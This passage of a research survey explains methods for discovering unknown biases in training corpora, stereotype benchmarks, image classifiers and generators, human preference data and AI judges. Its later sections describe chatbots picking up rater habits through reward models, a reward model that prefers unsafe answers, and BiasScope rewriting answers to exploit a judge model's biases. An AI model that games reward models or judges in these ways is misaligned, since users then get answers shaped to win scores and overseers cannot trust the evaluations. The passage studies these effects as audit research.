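Automatic language detection did not solve the problem. One widely used tool had an average precision of only 41% on the CCAligned samples. A better one raised the median share of correct text in the worst corpora from 14% to 44%, but threw away more than three-quarters of the correct sentences.

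The audit gives only rough estimates. One person judged each line, and on part of CCAligned, non-speakers agreed with speakers about whether a line was correct 79% of the time. When about half the lines in a corpus are correct, an estimate from 100 lines can easily be off by 10 percentage points. The estimates are still accurate enough to tell a good corpus from a useless one. But the team deliberately included the smallest corpora, so the 87 failures out of 205 don't show how common such failures are in general.

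Later work, including the FineWeb-CLaR audit, has also sampled each language separately, but that audit's automatic sorting of topics does not replace having speakers judge the text. Developers have also tried giving small languages more weight in training. Wang and colleagues raised the shares of seven small languages, which ranged from 0.001% to 0.267% of their data, to 1% each. This improved results for those languages with little effect on larger ones. It would also multiply any mislabelled text, so checking becomes more important.

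### Asking speakers which stereotypes they know

A test for stereotypes needs local knowledge as well as the right language. In *SeeGULL Multilingual*, Bhutani and Dev (2024) point out that English resources and their translations miss many stereotypes that are common elsewhere. Their own method starts with suggestions from a language model.

*SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) collected 304 stereotypes from 37 regions. Guided by an initial list of identities, 43 native or fluent speakers of 16 languages wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived. They translated these into English and then into the other languages, and marked the regions where they recognised each one. Gender stereotypes were by far the most widely shared.

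*SHADES* both discovers stereotypes and translates them. Asking speakers can bring up stereotypes that researchers elsewhere had never heard of, although the initial list influences which ones people remember. Testing a model on the finished list is a group audit, because it can only show whether the model reproduces stereotypes that somebody wrote down. The coverage is also uneven, since 19 of the 37 regions are Arabic-speaking and none is in southern or eastern Africa.

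To test a model, Mitchell and colleagues compare a stereotype, such as "Boys like blue", with a contrast, such as "Girls like blue". The bias score is

(1/|S|) log P(S | B) − (1/|C|) log P(C | B)

where B is the text that the two sentences share at the start, S and C are the tokens that differ, and |S| and |C| are the numbers of those tokens. A positive score means that the model finds the stereotype more probable. The highest average for gender was 0.43, for Chinese stereotypes about women in the largest version of Qwen2. But the score also depends on how common the words are. If a model finds "boys" more probable than "girls" in any sentence, it will seem to prefer stereotypes about boys.

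*Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) uses the *SHADES* statements to test whether models can identify which ones count as stereotypes in the United States, the Netherlands and China. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) avoids translating test items by drawing 12,000 of them from Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German. It translates only the search terms, which preserves the local wording but still limits the results to what those terms cover.

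In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) come closer to open-ended discovery. They asked 23 language models to write roughly 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as a job interview. Other models then extracted the character's remaining attributes from the story. The researchers looked for pairs of attributes that occurred together at least twice as often as expected and passed a significance test corrected for multiple testing.

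They had chosen the 19 attributes in advance, but had not specified which values would go together. Ten of the models disproportionately made high-income characters Jewish. A link between living in the countryside and being illiterate appeared almost only in languages associated with developing countries. About half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two languages.

Le Jeune and colleagues used ratings from 247 people in the United Kingdom to decide which associations were harmful. They chose a single country to keep the ratings consistent, and acknowledge that these raters may not recognise harmful stereotypes from elsewhere. The cause of an association can also be unclear. Stories in English linked Christians with several harmful stereotypes, possibly because the models associated Christians with working-class immigrants from Latin America.

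### Searching all countries together or one at a time

The version of Dollar Street that Nwatu and colleagues used has 4,704 photographs from India and 45 from Canada. Such differences create a dilemma for anyone searching for unknown biases, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a classifier errs on 10% of all photographs, but does worse on outdoor kitchens in a large country and on clay-pot coolers in a small one:

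| | Outdoor kitchens, large country | Clay-pot coolers, small country |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 2,000 | 40 |
| True error rate | 15% | 30% |
| Errors above the usual 10% | 100 | 8 |
| Photographs held out for testing | 1,000 | 20 |
| Held-out errors expected at 10% | 100 | 2 |
| Held-out errors expected at the true rate | 150 | 6 |

If a search of all the data ranks slices by their number of extra errors, the kitchens will rank far above the coolers, although the classifier does much worse on the coolers. If hundreds of slices from large countries rank above the coolers in this way, nobody may ever look at the coolers.

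Searching each country separately moves the coolers to the top of their country's list, but leaves too few photographs to confirm the problem. With 50 countries and ten candidates from each, the auditor has 500 tests to run, and the Bonferroni correction requires each to pass at the 0.01% level. A candidate with 20 photographs needs at least nine errors to pass. Even though the coolers' true error rate is three times the usual one, the chance of seeing that many errors is only 11%.

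Real photographs may provide even less evidence than these numbers indicate, because pictures from the same home have much in common. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) calculates its metrics over households rather than images because its version of Dollar Street covers only 289 households. If the 20 held-out photographs came from two homes, they would be closer to two observations than to 20.

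*StereoTales* shows how much a pooled search can miss. Le Jeune and colleagues found 784 associations when they combined all ten languages and 1,469 when they analysed each language separately. Of the 1,580 different associations found in total, 796 turned up only in the separate searches and 111 only in the pooled one. The separate searches had enough data because every model wrote 2,844 stories in every language.

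An auditor of existing photographs can't generate more, but can use the separate searches to choose a few candidates and then collect new data on those. With 200 new photographs of clay-pot coolers, the auditor would expect 60 errors rather than the usual 20, a large enough difference to pass even at the 0.01% level. If several countries have similar coolers, the auditor could also combine their photographs, provided local people agree they show the same thing.

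## Image models and biases proposed by a language model

An image generator can make hundreds of pictures from any prompt, so the hard part of auditing one is knowing which biases to look for. Most people would think to compare men and women in pictures of doctors, but few would check whether every dog is standing on grass. In 2024, a method called OpenBias used a language model to read captions and suggest possible biases. Researchers have since extended the idea to image classifiers, and some have replaced the suggestions with a search for prompts that reveal biases.

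### Captions, questions and counts

*OpenBias* (2024) has three stages:

1. A language model reads a set of captions and proposes attributes that might be skewed, with a question and possible answers for each. For "a doctor talking to a patient", it might propose the doctor's gender, with the answers "male" and "female".
2. The image generator makes several pictures from each caption.
3. A visual question-answering model, which takes a picture and a question as input, chooses one of the answers for each picture.

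The score measures how uneven the answers are. If p(c) is the share of pictures with answer c, the entropy of the answers is

H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

Entropy is 0 when every picture has the same answer. With K possible answers, it reaches its maximum, log₂ K, when all of them are equally common. The bias score is

1 − H / log₂ K

so 0 means a perfectly even split and 1 means that all the pictures have the same answer.

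Suppose 90 of 100 pictures show a male doctor and 10 show a female doctor. The entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.469 bits. The maximum for two answers is 1 bit, so the score is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531.

The score also depends on how many answers the language model lists, even if some of them never occur:

| Split between the two answers that occur | 2 answers listed | 3 answers listed | 10 answers listed |
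|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| 70/30 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| 90/10 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Ranking different attributes by their scores is risky because the score depends on the number of possible answers. An even split between two answers scores higher when ten answers are possible than a 90/10 split does when only two are. Small samples also raise the score. If a generator produces ten answers with equal probability, a sample of ten pictures will score 0.23 on average, although the true score is zero.

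The researchers compared the scores with people's judgements. The most common answer matched people's choice 67% of the time. The average error in the scores was 0.15, which is more than the entire score for a 70/30 split, so the method is better at finding extreme skews than at measuring moderate ones.

Some of the error comes from the answering model, whose accuracy on race was only 55.9%. OpenBias also drops pictures for which the answer is "unknown". If the answer for the doctor's gender is "unknown" in 80 of 100 pictures, OpenBias computes the score from the other 20, which may be the most stereotyped.

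Small visual details are another weak point. On its own benchmark, *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that OpenBias detected 31.1% of the biases and AutoDebias detected 91.6%. But the benchmark included details such as "spiky hair" and "sleeve tattoo", which OpenBias was not designed to find, and AutoDebias had ten examples to work from.

*TIBET* proposes possible biases for any prompt and tests them with counterfactual versions of it. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) examines how individual words in a prompt influence the bias.

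### Proposing biases for a classifier

Early methods for classifiers could find biased attributes but not name them. With Li and Xu's 2021 method, a person had to look at a row of generated images and say what was changing. DebiAN (Li, Hoogs and Xu, 2022) also leaves the groups it finds unnamed. It trains two networks in turn. One looks for groups of images that the classifier treats differently, and the other, the classifier itself, learns to treat those groups more equally.

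*Classifier-to-Bias* (Guimard, D’Incà and colleagues, 2025) needs only a classifier and a description of its task, including the class names. For the class "birdhouse", a language model might propose shape as an attribute, with the values rectangular, cylindrical and spherical. The language model then writes a caption for each combination, such as "a photo of a spherical birdhouse". A search engine or CLIP finds 20 matching photographs per caption, and the classifier labels them.

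The bias score for a value is the classifier's accuracy on those photographs minus its average accuracy for the attribute's other values. If it recognises 90% of rectangular birdhouses, 80% of cylindrical ones and 60% of spherical ones, the score for spherical birdhouses is 0.6 − (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = −0.25. The method doesn't require an estimate of how common spherical birdhouses ought to be, because its standard is equal accuracy across values.

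Guimard and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with labelled attributes, CelebA (celebrity faces) and ImageNet-X (everyday photographs). They treated an accuracy gap of more than 5 percentage points as a bias and checked how many of the biases in the labelled data the method and Bias-to-Text each found. Bias-to-Text needs labelled images and extracts keywords from captions of the misclassified ones.

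| | Found, right direction | Found, wrong direction | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: Bias-to-Text | 4.5% | 3.1% | 92.3% |
| CelebA: Classifier-to-Bias (Bing) | 12.3% | 6.9% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet-X: Bias-to-Text | 2.4% | 2.2% | 95.4% |
| ImageNet-X: Classifier-to-Bias (CLIP) | 11.2% | 11.3% | 77.5% |

The ImageNet-X rows are for one of the four classifiers tested, and the others gave similar results. Classifier-to-Bias found more of the known biases on both datasets, but on ImageNet-X it got the direction of the bias wrong as often as right.

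One likely reason is the small number of photographs. If a classifier's true accuracy is 80% for both values of an attribute, its measured accuracy on two samples of 20 photographs will differ by more than 5 percentage points about 55% of the time. The photographs also often failed to match their captions. A visual question-answering model detected both the right object and the right attribute in fewer than half of them.

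Most of the misses happened earlier, when the language model proposed biases. Its proposals covered only about 29% of the known biases in CelebA and 33% in ImageNet-X, so better photographs could not have revealed the rest. However, the matching was strict and may have rejected some proposals that meant much the same as a labelled attribute.

Between 67% and 83% of the biases the method reported had no counterpart in the labels, which Guimard and colleagues see as evidence that it discovers new biases. Some are plausible, such as lower accuracy on minibuses at night. Others are mistakes, such as the absence of a lighthouse, which was among the strongest biases reported for lighthouses. Given the small samples, many of the rest could be due to chance. When the researchers used a question-answering model to check the reported biases on the original datasets, agreement was between 0.20 and 0.32,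 on a scale from −1 (always opposite biases) to 1 (full agreement).

Guimard and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may miss biases that are apparent only from the data. They point out that methods based on a classifier's errors, such as slice discovery methods, can't find a bias that the dataset has no examples of. They suggest that the two approaches complement each other.

### Names from the classifier's own mistakes

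Ciranni, Molinaro and colleagues (2024) take the second approach in *Say My Name*. For each class, they collect images that the classifier correctly assigned to that class and images that it wrongly assigned there. The classifier may be relying on whatever the two sets share. For example, if it has learned to recognise water instead of waterbirds, both sets will contain many images that show the sea.

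The method works as follows:

1. During training, find the point at which the classifier is most confident in its mistakes. For a finished classifier, skip this step.
2. Choose ten correctly classified images that represent the class well in the classifier's own embedding space, and add the images wrongly assigned to the class.
3. Have a captioning model describe each image, and keep the words that appear in at least 15% of the captions.
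4. Compute text embeddings of the captions and average them, giving the correct and misclassified images equal weight. Subtract the average for all classes to remove what they have in common, such as "face" in a collection of portraits.
5. Rank the words by cosine similarity to the result, and discard weak matches and words that describe the class itself.

The researchers tried this on Waterbirds, a dataset in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land. The top words included "sea" and "ocean" for waterbirds and "tree" and "forest" for landbirds. For a classifier of blond hair trained on CelebA, the top word for blond people was "woman". Accuracy fell on images that went against these patterns, from 96% to 47% on Waterbirds and from 93% to 68% on CelebA.

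These drops confirm that the biases are real, but researchers already knew about both. The method was also used to look for less-studied biases in ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. It linked crayfish with "meal" and "food" because many photographs showed plates and tables. For nails, which the classifier often confused with mushrooms, it returned words such as "metal" and "rusted". The researchers looked at the photographs and concluded that these words only described nails. The confusion seemed to come from the similar shapes of nails and mushrooms, which none of the words conveyed.

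### Searching for prompts that give similar pictures

Another way round the language model's limited proposals is to search for prompts instead of attributes. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, look for prompts to which an image generator responds with pictures that are all alike. They use a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates and alters them:

1. A language model writes 15 short prompts.
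2. The generator makes 15 images from each prompt, and the language model writes 15 variations that fill in details the prompt leaves open. For "a photo of a doctor", these include a female doctor and a doctor in a busy emergency room.
3. A bias score measures how well the images cover the variations.
4. The language model writes two altered versions of each of the five most biased prompts, for example by changing "a doctor" to "a nurse". It adds five new prompts to make 15 again, and the process repeats from step 2.

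To compute the score, CLIP measures the similarity Sᵢⱼ between each variation i and each image j. The method finds the best-matching image for every variation and takes the fourth-lowest of these 15 similarities. If no image shows a female doctor, that variation will have a poor best match. The method then does the same in reverse, to catch images that fit none of the variations. The score is

½ (Q[maxⱼ Sᵢⱼ] + Q[maxᵢ Sᵢⱼ]) / mean(Sᵢⱼ)

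where Q is the fourth-lowest value. Dividing by the mean makes different prompts comparable. A lower score means more bias, and the most biased prompts scored about 1.015, so even these best matches were only about 1.5% above the average similarity.

The variations with the poorest matches show what is missing. The gaps were most often in the setting. FLUX.1 Schnell, for example, always showed a playing dog on grass. When the researchers told the language model to vary gender, race and age, the search also found a prompt for which FLUX generated only male scientists. Of the four generators they compared, Stable Diffusion 1.4, the oldest, was the least biased by this measure, and FLUX was the most biased.

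People mostly agreed with the search. Cohen and colleagues showed participants images from a prompt the search had found and images from a random prompt, and asked which set looked less biased. A majority chose the search's prompt as less biased in only 4 of 40 comparisons. The score's correlation with people's choices was 0.71. This may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the setting for Q that gave the highest correlation in this study.

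### Biases that OpenBias missed

Cohen and colleagues also ran OpenBias on captions from an existing dataset and on prompts that their own search had found. These are some of the cases it missed:

| Prompt | What OpenBias considered | What MineTheGap found missing |
|---|---|---|
| The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it | The person's gender, age and activity, though the pictures showed no person | Other places, or a child |
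| A person wears purple and black striped socks | Whether the socks were purple or black | The rest of the person and the surroundings |
| A young boy with face paint all over his face | Colour of the paint, and the child's gender and age | Other designs and clothes, such as tiger stripes or a cloak |
| A hedgehog nestled in a handwoven rattan basket | The animal and the material, both already stated in the prompt | Other surroundings, such as a rustic cabin |
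| A lioness walking in tall grass | The animal, its colour and the height of the grass | "A lioness strolling in a landscape of tall grass" and similar phrases |

The first four show a limitation of OpenBias. It generates questions about things mentioned in the caption, but the pictures may lack variety in ways the caption doesn't suggest. Across 200 prompts from the search, it proposed only 19 different attributes.

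The lioness example is less convincing, because the "missing" versions mean almost the same as the prompt. If the variations hardly differ, no image can match one of them much better than another, so the score tends to be low even if the images are varied. MineTheGap may therefore report some prompts only because the language model produced variations that were too similar. Cohen and colleagues also chose these examples themselves and did not report cases in which OpenBias found something that their method missed.

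The researchers did make one numerical comparison, using pictures of people in 40 occupations. They compared each method's ranking of the occupations by bias with how far each occupation's US workforce is from an equal split of men and women. The rank correlation was 0.72 for MineTheGap and 0.64 for OpenBias. With only 40 occupations, a difference of this size could easily be chance. The researchers also chose MineTheGap's embedding model, CLIP, because it did best on this test, and with two other models the correlation fell to 0.63 and 0.62.

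### Wording that changes who appears

Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, also search for prompts, but they choose the attribute in advance. To find prompts that produce pictures of men, a language model writes a prompt piece by piece, with instructions not to reveal gender. At each step, the method keeps the versions with the highest values of

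log P(s) + λ log P(male | s)

P(s) is the probability that the language model gives to the prompt s, so this term favours natural wording. P(male | s) is the average probability that the pictures will show a man, estimated by small classifiers from the image generator's internal activations. A higher λ gives more weight to bias. An older technique without a language model produced prompts such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody", which are of little use to an auditor.

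The researchers tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions that other teams had modified to reduce bias. The table gives the share of pictures that showed men:

| Source of the prompts | Original model | Fine-tuned version | Version corrected during generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Language model | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Language model told to add subtle bias | 85% | 73% | 46% |
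| Search with λ = 100 | 91% | 76% | 67% |

The 53% in the first row looks balanced because it combines occupations that the original model shows mostly as men with others it shows mostly as women. An auditor who pooled all these pictures would get an entropy score of only 0.003 and miss both biases.

The search's clearest gain is in the last column. For the fine-tuned version, the search did no better than asking a language model for biased prompts, since any difference was within the margin of error of about 5 points. Some of the wording the search found would be hard to guess. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 showed artists as men 58% of the time, but adding "focusing intently" to the prompt raised this to 79%.

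Plitsis and colleagues removed prompts that revealed the person's gender. At λ = 100, these made up 10% to 22% of the prompts written to produce men. But one of their published prompts that yields female doctors still contains the words "her patient's well-being", so the prompt itself specifies a woman. The method also can't reveal an attribute unless someone has trained a classifier to detect it, so it is a group audit in which only the triggering words are unknown.

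### When an even split is the wrong standard

OpenBias gives its best score to an even split, but this is not always what one would want. Nobody expects half of all pictures of rainbows to show the sky at night. For occupations, an alternative is to compare the pictures with the real workforce. If q(c) is the share that answer c ought to have, the distance from this standard in bits is

D = Σ p(c) log₂ (p(c) / q(c))

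This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. When q is an even split between two answers, D equals the OpenBias score. Suppose that a generator shows 90% men in each of three occupations. Using the US workforce figures that Cohen and colleagues list, the results are:

| Occupation | Men in the US workforce | D from an even split | D from the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning installer | 98.5% | 0.53 | 0.16 (too few men) |
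| Architect | 68.4% | 0.53 | 0.19 (too many men) |
| Artist | 45.8% | 0.53 | 0.63 (too many men) |

The makeup of the workforce is a reasonable standard for a picture meant to show what an occupation looks like today, but a poor one for a recruitment poster meant to attract people who rarely enter the occupation. Figures for the United States also may not apply elsewhere. For most of the attributes that a language model might propose, such as the kind of basket a hedgehog sits in, there are no statistics. An even split needs no data, and it can work as a first filter if a person then decides which skews matter.

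The test with 40 occupations does not help to choose between these standards. A method scores well on it by ranking occupations according to how unequal their workforces are, so a generator that reproduced the 98.5% exactly would probably rank as highly biased.

Cohen and colleagues argue that the ideal standard is the range of pictures people would expect from a prompt. Nobody knows this range, so they approximate it with the language model's variations. This avoids treating every answer as equally likely, but the variations are themselves biased, as the researchers acknowledge. Of the 15 variations they list for "a photo of a doctor", only two mention gender and none mentions race or age, while most describe the setting or what the doctor is doing. Those for "a landmark in daylight" include a cityscape in artificial light, so a generator could score worse for following the prompt.

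## Human preference data and the habits it teaches

Preference data record which of two or more answers to the same prompt a person preferred. Developers use them to train chatbots on requests that have no single correct answer. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, comparisons between answers take the place of correct outputs. Developers first train a reward model to give higher scores to the answers people chose, and then train the chatbot to write answers that score well. If the raters have an unnoticed habit, such as favouring answers with bullet points, the reward model learns it, and so does the chatbot.

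Training can turn a weak preference among raters into a strong habit in the chatbot. Reward models usually set the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two answers' scores. If raters pick the answer with bullet points 60% of the time when the answers are otherwise equally good, a model that fits their choices will give bullet points a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The chatbot can get that bonus on every answer, so it may end up using bullet points nearly all the time.

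### Finding a habit without guessing it

Most studies of such habits test for one that researchers already suspect, such as a taste for long or flattering answers. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) searches for habits without specifying them in advance. It first looks for how paired answers differ, then tests which differences predict people's choices. The first step is useful on its own because it shows what raters had to choose between. As *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, they can't choose a viewpoint that none of the answers contains.

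The method has four steps:

1. Compute an embedding of each answer and subtract one from the other, to represent how the two differ.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. It learns 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strongly active, and ask it to describe what separates the answers. Have another model label 300 other pairs using only that description, and discard the feature if the labels don't correlate significantly with its values.
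4. For each remaining feature, fit a logistic regression that predicts people's choices from the feature and the difference in length.

The method uses people's choices only in the last step, so they can't influence which features the search finds. This avoids the problem with Bissoto and colleagues' X-ray slices, which the classifier's own predictions helped form.

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an embedding x as a list of feature values z, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list. In one common version, training minimises

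‖x̂ − x‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where x̂ is the rebuilt embedding and ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute feature values. The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance. Another version drops the second term and simply keeps the K largest features. Movva and colleagues use a variant of this, and also train the first eight features to rebuild the embedding by themselves, so that these capture the broadest differences.

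Suppose that embeddings have only three numbers, that the difference between answers A and B is (0.8, 0.1, −0.5), and that the network has learned one feature for each number: use of lists, formality and refusal. If it can keep only two features, it keeps lists at 0.8 and refusal at −0.5. Dropping formality gives a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01, and the remaining features show that A uses more lists and B refuses more.

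In the penalty version with λ = 0.2, the loss is 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28 for keeping all three values and 0.01 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.27 for dropping formality, so this version drops formality too. Because of the penalty, shrinking the other two values to 0.7 and −0.4 lowers the loss further, to 0.25, even though the rebuilt embedding is less accurate.

### How much the features explain

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. One comes from LMArena, a public website where people submit prompts and vote between the answers of two randomly selected models. One LMArena release covering about three months of 2025 has roughly 136,000 votes, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026). *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) describes PRISM, in which raters score answers from 1 to 100, and Community Alignment, in which they pick the best of four. HH-RLHF is an early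 collection of comparisons for helpful and harmless dialogue. In the Reddit data, upvotes count as choices. The other two datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF and the Tulu 3 mixture.

The researchers removed non-English prompts and questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems. Embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct, so the method would often miss the main reason people preferred one answer to such a question over another.

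To see how much of people's choices the features could explain, they compared them with a reward model trained on the same data. An AUC of 0.5 again means guessing:

| Dataset | AUC of reward model | AUC of features | Share of the gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.716 | 0.700 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.722 | 0.671 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.769 | 0.687 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.833 | 0.717 | 65% |
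| HH-RLHF | 0.789 | 0.587 | 30% |

The average share is 67%, which is high for about four active features per pair. But on HH-RLHF the features miss most of what a reward model can learn, so finding no worrying feature there would be little reassurance. One cause may be that the method uses only the answers. When the researchers added information about how each answer related to its prompt to a model based on ordinary embeddings, its AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674.

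The features' names are also approximate. On average, a feature's correlation with labels based on its description was 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match. Simpler ways of splitting up the embeddings did worse, averaging 0.20 for the individual embedding dimensions that varied most and 0.13 for principal component analysis.

As another check, the researchers compared the features with the written explanations that some Community Alignment raters gave for their choices. A language model judged that 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features. It also judged that 33% matched when it was given random inactive features instead, so some of the 60% are probably loose matches.

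### Preferences that nobody had asked about

Some of the preferences were familiar, such as a liking for direct answers. Others were less so:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 points |
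| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on controversial topics | −14 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 points |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 points |

The change is the difference in an answer's win rate between pairs where it has more of the feature and pairs where the other answer does, at equal length. A change of −31 points means that when two answers are otherwise equal, the one that refuses wins about 34.5% of the time and the other wins 65.5%.

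The sustainability result is the hardest to foresee. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability usually had nothing to do with the question. The dataset's makers had asked one model for four answers with "diverse values", so a beginner who wanted to build a website might be told to choose a host that runs on renewable energy. Raters understandably preferred the other answers. Indifference to the environment seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

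A reward model could still learn to mark down any mention of sustainability, even when the user asks about it. The researchers base their explanation on reading examples and did not report a test that separates questions about the environment from other questions. One rater in their data praised a restaurant recommendation partly for its sustainable ingredients, which weakly supports the explanation.

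Preferences also conflicted between datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it on HH-RLHF. Developers often mix several datasets for training, so they may unknowingly train a model on contradictory signals.

Raters within one dataset disagreed too. In Community Alignment, writing an answer in prose instead of lists lowered its win rate by 48 points, more than any other feature did, yet the researchers estimate that 18% of raters prefer prose. They also found that some preferences varied with raters' country, age, education, gender or politics. The dislike of sustainability, for example, varied with country and politics. They searched for features before comparing groups, so they didn't have to guess what the groups might disagree about.

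### Reversing a thousand choices

On LMArena, the refusal feature was most active when one model had refused a sexual or harmful request and the other had complied. Voters nearly always chose the model that complied. To test how these votes affect a model trained on them, Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 of the pairs in which the feature was strongest, swapped the chosen and rejected answers, and trained a reward model on the altered data.

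The original reward model scored 8.9% on the safety part of RewardBench 2, where guessing gives 25%. It had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Reversing 1,000 choices raised the score to 46.2% without significantly changing performance on the other parts of the test. This is much stronger evidence than the regression, because it shows that these particular choices affect what a model learns. The improved model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

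The same reversal changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots, which uses the Elo scale. A 100-point lead on that scale corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. After the reversal, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. Whether the new ranking is better depends on how one views refusals. The method can find that voters dislike refusals, but the researchers chose to treat those votes as mistakes.

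### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have done badly in some direct comparisons. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss two large ones. Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers that used the language model's internal representations directly. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model, detected them better than sparse autoencoders did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better at making a model bring up a given concept. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on sparse autoencoders lower priority.

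Peng and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in June 2025, reply that all these tasks start from a known concept. Someone who already wants to detect basketball players doesn't need a list of features, and an embedding rebuilt from a few features loses information that a classifier could use. A list is needed when the auditor doesn't know which concepts matter, and neither a classifier nor a prompt about basketball supplies one. Mistakes also do less harm in discovery, because once a feature has suggested a concept, the auditor can label the data for that concept directly, without the autoencoder.

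This explains the failures well, but it doesn't show that sparse autoencoders are better than other discovery methods. The position paper also shares two authors with *What's In My Human Feedback?*, which it cites as a success. *What's In My Human Feedback?* provides more direct evidence by comparing its autoencoder with Inverse Constitutional AI, which has a language model read pairs and propose principles behind people's choices. Across five datasets, 43 of the autoencoder's top 50 features predicted choices significantly, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed the dislike of refusals on LMArena, but the two methods tied on PKU-SafeRLHF.

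The line between known and unknown concepts is not absolute either, as Peng and colleagues concede. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) started from a known bias, reward models' preference for formatted text. They wrote 500 answers with and without formatting, found the ten features that responded most consistently to the difference, and switched them off. Accuracy on the hardest part of a benchmark rose by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models.

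### One set of features for any text

Movva and colleagues train a new autoencoder for each dataset, but Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, reuse a single large one. They run each document through a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and record which of the autoencoder's 65,536 features are active anywhere in the text. They then describe how two datasets differ by comparing how often each feature occurs in them. Zhong and colleagues used a language model to produce the same kind of description for web text. The autoencoder method cost between an eighth and a half as much as the language-model methods that Jiang, Sun and colleagues tested.

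The toolkit also looks for features that occur together more often than expected by chance. It ignores pairs with similar names, such as "dog" and "pet", because their link is obvious. To test it, the researchers hid ten texts with an odd combination of features, such as Croatian with many emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The toolkit recovered the planted combinations. A language model given the same texts in ten shuffled orders found them in only some of those orders.

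The most convincing result came from Tulu 3, a chatbot with public training data. In a sample of 10,000 training examples, features for mathematics and lists in the prompt were correlated with a feature for "hope" in the answer, because many answers to mathematics problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". The data's creators had asked a model to include it. When Jiang and colleagues gave Tulu 3 new prompts, they found that it had learned the phrase and used it most when a problem had several parts and involved a character. It also used the phrase in some coding problems. A related Llama model never used the phrase.

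The new prompts matter because the toolkit can compare about 1.9 billion pairs of features, and some pairs will occur together by chance. Another weakness is that only 61,521 of the ready-made features have names, possibly because the company that supplied them removed many of those related to harmful content. An auditor who relied on these features might therefore miss the kind of preference that Movva and colleagues found on LMArena.

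### Looking for habits in the judge

Auditors can also search for habits in a model that judges answers, even without its training data. If adding a trait to an answer changes the model's verdict, this is better evidence that the trait affects the verdict than a correlation between traits and choices, provided that the rewriting changes nothing else.

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, begin with seven known biases, such as a preference for longer answers. BiasScope works in rounds:

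1. A "teacher" model rewrites the worse answer in each pair to exploit one of the known biases.
2. The judge picks an answer and explains why. When it wrongly picks the rewritten one, it has to explain its reasoning further.
3. The teacher reads these explanations and names any new biases it sees, merging similar ones.
4. The teacher rewrites the worse answers in a separate test set to exploit each new bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias joins the list for the next round.

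In tests on seven small open models, BiasScope accepted 14 to 48 new biases per model, including a tendency to overvalue unusual information. Rewriting the test answers to exploit these biases raised error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

The number of accepted biases is less meaningful than it looks. A candidate is accepted if it raises the error rate at all, so about half of the useless candidates would pass if rewriting only changed some verdicts at random. The average rise is too high because it includes only the accepted biases. The judge with 48 accepted biases was also the weakest, and its error rate of 48.6% before any rewriting means its verdicts were close to chance. For one Llama model, the count was 29 with one teacher and 9 with another.

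On a different test set, rewriting raised the Llama model's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but it also made the answers longer. When Lai and colleagues cut them back to about their original length, the error rate was only 27.9%. They conclude that length is not the main cause, because some of the increase remained. But only 3 of the 21.5 percentage points remained, which suggests that length may explain most of the increase. Cutting the answers could also have removed the passages that exploited the other biases, so the test can't show how much of the increase was due to length.

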